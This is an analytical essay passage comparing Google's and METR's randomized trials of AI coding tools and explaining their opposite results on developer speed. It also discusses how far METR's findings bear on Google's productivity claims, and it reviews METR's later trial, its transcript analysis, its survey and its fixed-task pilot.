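### The two trials side by side

| | Google, summer 2024 | METR, February to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 96 Google engineers | 16 open-source developers |
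| Familiarity with the code | Unfamiliar | Five years on the repository, on average |
| Task | One task, the same for everyone | 246 tasks from the developers' own projects |
| AI tools | Code completion, Smart Paste, Natural Language to Code | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Unit of randomization | Person | Task |
| Source of times | Activity logs | Developers' own records |
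| Revisions after code review | Not counted | Counted |
| Change in time | −21% (−40% to +3%) | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

The results of Google's and METR's trials also have opposite signs on other measures. The change in raw average minutes was −16% in Google's trial and +34% in METR's. Measured on log time without controls, the change was −26% in Google's trial and +23% in METR's.

METR's interval is narrower on the log scale even though its trial had a sixth as many participants. Each developer did about 15 tasks, and their forecasts predicted the actual times fairly well, which removed much of the noise. Google's researchers had only one time per engineer, and their controls explained little of the variation. But results from 16 people are weak evidence about developers in general, even if each person does many tasks.

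Using the developers' own records of their hours instead of activity logs probably made little difference here. Becker and colleagues also measured time from screen recordings, which showed a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from the developers' records of the same tasks.

Time spent on revisions after code review doesn't explain much of the 34% raw gap either. Revisions averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that is not statistically significant. Since the average task took two hours, the raw gap is about 34 minutes, and revisions account for only 6 of them.

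Neither trial counted reviewers' time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the gains did not fully carry through to software output. A trial that times only the person writing the code would miss this extra work.

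### Why the results have opposite signs

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two estimates. Their intervals overlap only between +2% and +3%. On the log scale, the estimates are 0.41 apart, with a combined standard error of about 0.16, so a gap this large would arise about 1% of the time if AI had the same effect in both settings.

The effect of AI may vary a great deal from one setting to another. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that if results varied as much as they do in medical and economic trials, repeats of METR's trial could plausibly find that developers take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. On that assumption, it isn't surprising for two trials to find opposite effects, though the estimate doesn't show which differences between the settings matter.

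METR fairly objects that Google's task was artificial, but giving everyone the same task also removes some errors that METR had to correct or check for. Everyone in Google's trial faced the same difficulty, whereas METR's raw slowdown of 34% fell to 19% after correcting for unequal difficulty. METR's developers also chose the order of their tasks, could let a task grow as they worked, and deliberately dropped 24 tasks. Becker and colleagues found no sign that the dropped tasks biased the result.

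The objection is more convincing when it concerns a particular feature of the task, such as what counts as finishing it. Google's engineers only had to pass a set of tests, while METR's developers had to meet the standards of a mature project, including its rules on style and documentation. Becker and colleagues report preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of such tasks right but left out documentation or important tests. Google's standard for completion would therefore favour AI, but neither trial measured the size of this effect.

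Familiarity with the code is a better-supported explanation for the slowdown. In the second half of METR's trial, developers rated their experience with each type of task before they knew whether they could use AI. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best and on those they could do without looking anything up. By contrast, one developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points when code changes) for the first time estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

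Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large time savings in unfamiliar code, which is what Google's participants faced. However, they call the evidence on familiarity moderate, and they examined 21 possible factors with too little data to confirm any one of them. Familiarity was not randomly assigned, so the familiar tasks may also have differed in other ways. The data support familiarity as part of the explanation for the gap between −21% and +19%, but not as all of it.

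The evidence on codebase size and age comes mostly from developers' comments. Several said AI did worse on large, complex code or lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. This is plausible, but Google's engineers also worked within a large company's internal infrastructure, even if the service they built was new.

Better tools at Google can't explain the difference between the trials' results, because METR's developers had newer and more capable models. The type of tool may matter, though. An engineer can ignore a poor code completion within seconds, but using an agent means spending time writing a request, waiting for the output and checking it. METR's developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and one reported wasting at least an hour on a failed attempt. On AI-allowed tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Neither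 trial compared types of tool, so this explanation is conjecture.

Lack of practice is another common explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of METR's developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them about as much as it slowed the rest. The paper shows a time saving of roughly 25% for the one developer it recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. Another developer later said they had misreported their experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including them brings the estimated saving to about zero.

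### What METR's trial means for Pichai's claims

METR's developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but the increase isn't statistically significant (p = .16). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, later analyzed the ten developers who had some tasks where they could use AI and some where they couldn't. They added more lines with AI, and the 95% interval for the ratio, 1.22 to 2.57, excludes a ratio of 1, meaning no difference.

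Taken at face value, the 47% means that developers using AI produced about 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 / 1.19) but finished about 16% fewer tasks in the same time (1 / 1.19 = 0.84), so the volume of code can be a misleading measure of productivity. If they still typed as many lines by hand as they would have without AI, and AI supplied the rest, AI's share of the code was 32% (0.47 / 1.47), close to the share Pichai gave for Google in 2025. A company could therefore report a similar share while its developers were getting slower.

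Kwa thinks code volume can still be informative if one accounts for work other than coding. In his simplest model, someone who used to spend a share β of their time coding and now produces M times as much code gets M^β times as much done overall. The model assumes the new code is worth as much per line as the old, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

If Pichai's 30% rise from October 2026 refers to changelists, and coding takes up 43% of the week, this model gives a gain of about 12% (1.3^0.43 = 1.12). That is close to the 10% he gave for velocity, but there would be no gain if engineers had just split the same work into more changelists.

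METR's slowdown is also a reason to be careful about extending Google's 21% to a whole week of work, because the gain depends heavily on the type of coding engineers do. A 21% saving on 43% of the week would match Pichai's 10%. But if engineers spent half of that time on code they knew well, and AI made that work 19% slower, the gain would fall to about 0.4%. The true figure for Google could be much better, since its tools and engineers differ from those in METR's trial.

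The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the measured effect comes close to zero but stays far from the developers' estimates, so METR considered making the misjudgment its headline finding. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting that tasks would take 39% less time with AI and machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

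The developers were generally reasonable judges of their work. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, which is what a company needs to know to estimate a gain in velocity.

Google has not said whether its 10% figure relies on engineers' own estimates. A 10% gain in capacity means the same work takes about 9% less time, and METR's developers misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points. If Google did rely on self-reports, an error a quarter as large would be enough to account for the whole gain. If it used activity logs, engineers' misjudgments wouldn't affect the figure.

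Companies can let outsiders check such claims, but the public may not see much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to non-public information about how AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### METR's follow-up and later studies

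In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. METR (2026) estimates that time changed by −18% for the returning developers (−38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%), but both intervals include zero.

The returning developers' result is close to Google's −21%, even though they were experienced contributors to their open-source projects. This suggests that familiarity with the code doesn't rule out a time saving once the tools improve. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature. If size and age were the main obstacles, AI should have helped these developers more, but their estimated saving was smaller. The intervals are too wide to put much weight on either comparison.

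METR regards the estimates as unreliable because of selection effects. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

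Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. They keep two out of the trial on which AI would save 70% of the time, and AI saves 4% on the other eight. The trial would record a saving of 4%, but the saving across all ten tasks would be 17%. Because developers hold back tasks like these, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It also warns that the estimates are only very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown since early 2025.

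Coding agents made task times harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher tried to estimate time savings without a trial, using 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time seven METR staff actually spent.

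The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, or 33% to 92% less time. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper limit. The AI model usually gave longer estimates than people did, and staff sometimes used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped. The savings also apply only to the part of the day staff spent working with the agent.

Self-reports suggest large gains too. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast, or in 67% less time. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the difference may be that people use AI to quickly build things they didn't need very much.

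There are good reasons to doubt these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the perception gap, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

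By late 2026, METR was trying a design closer to Google's. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and given eight hours to make the same program for training an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours, or 45% less time, to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had AI, nobody had a reason to refuse to work without it, but the pilot didn't measure how much time either model saves compared with using no AI.
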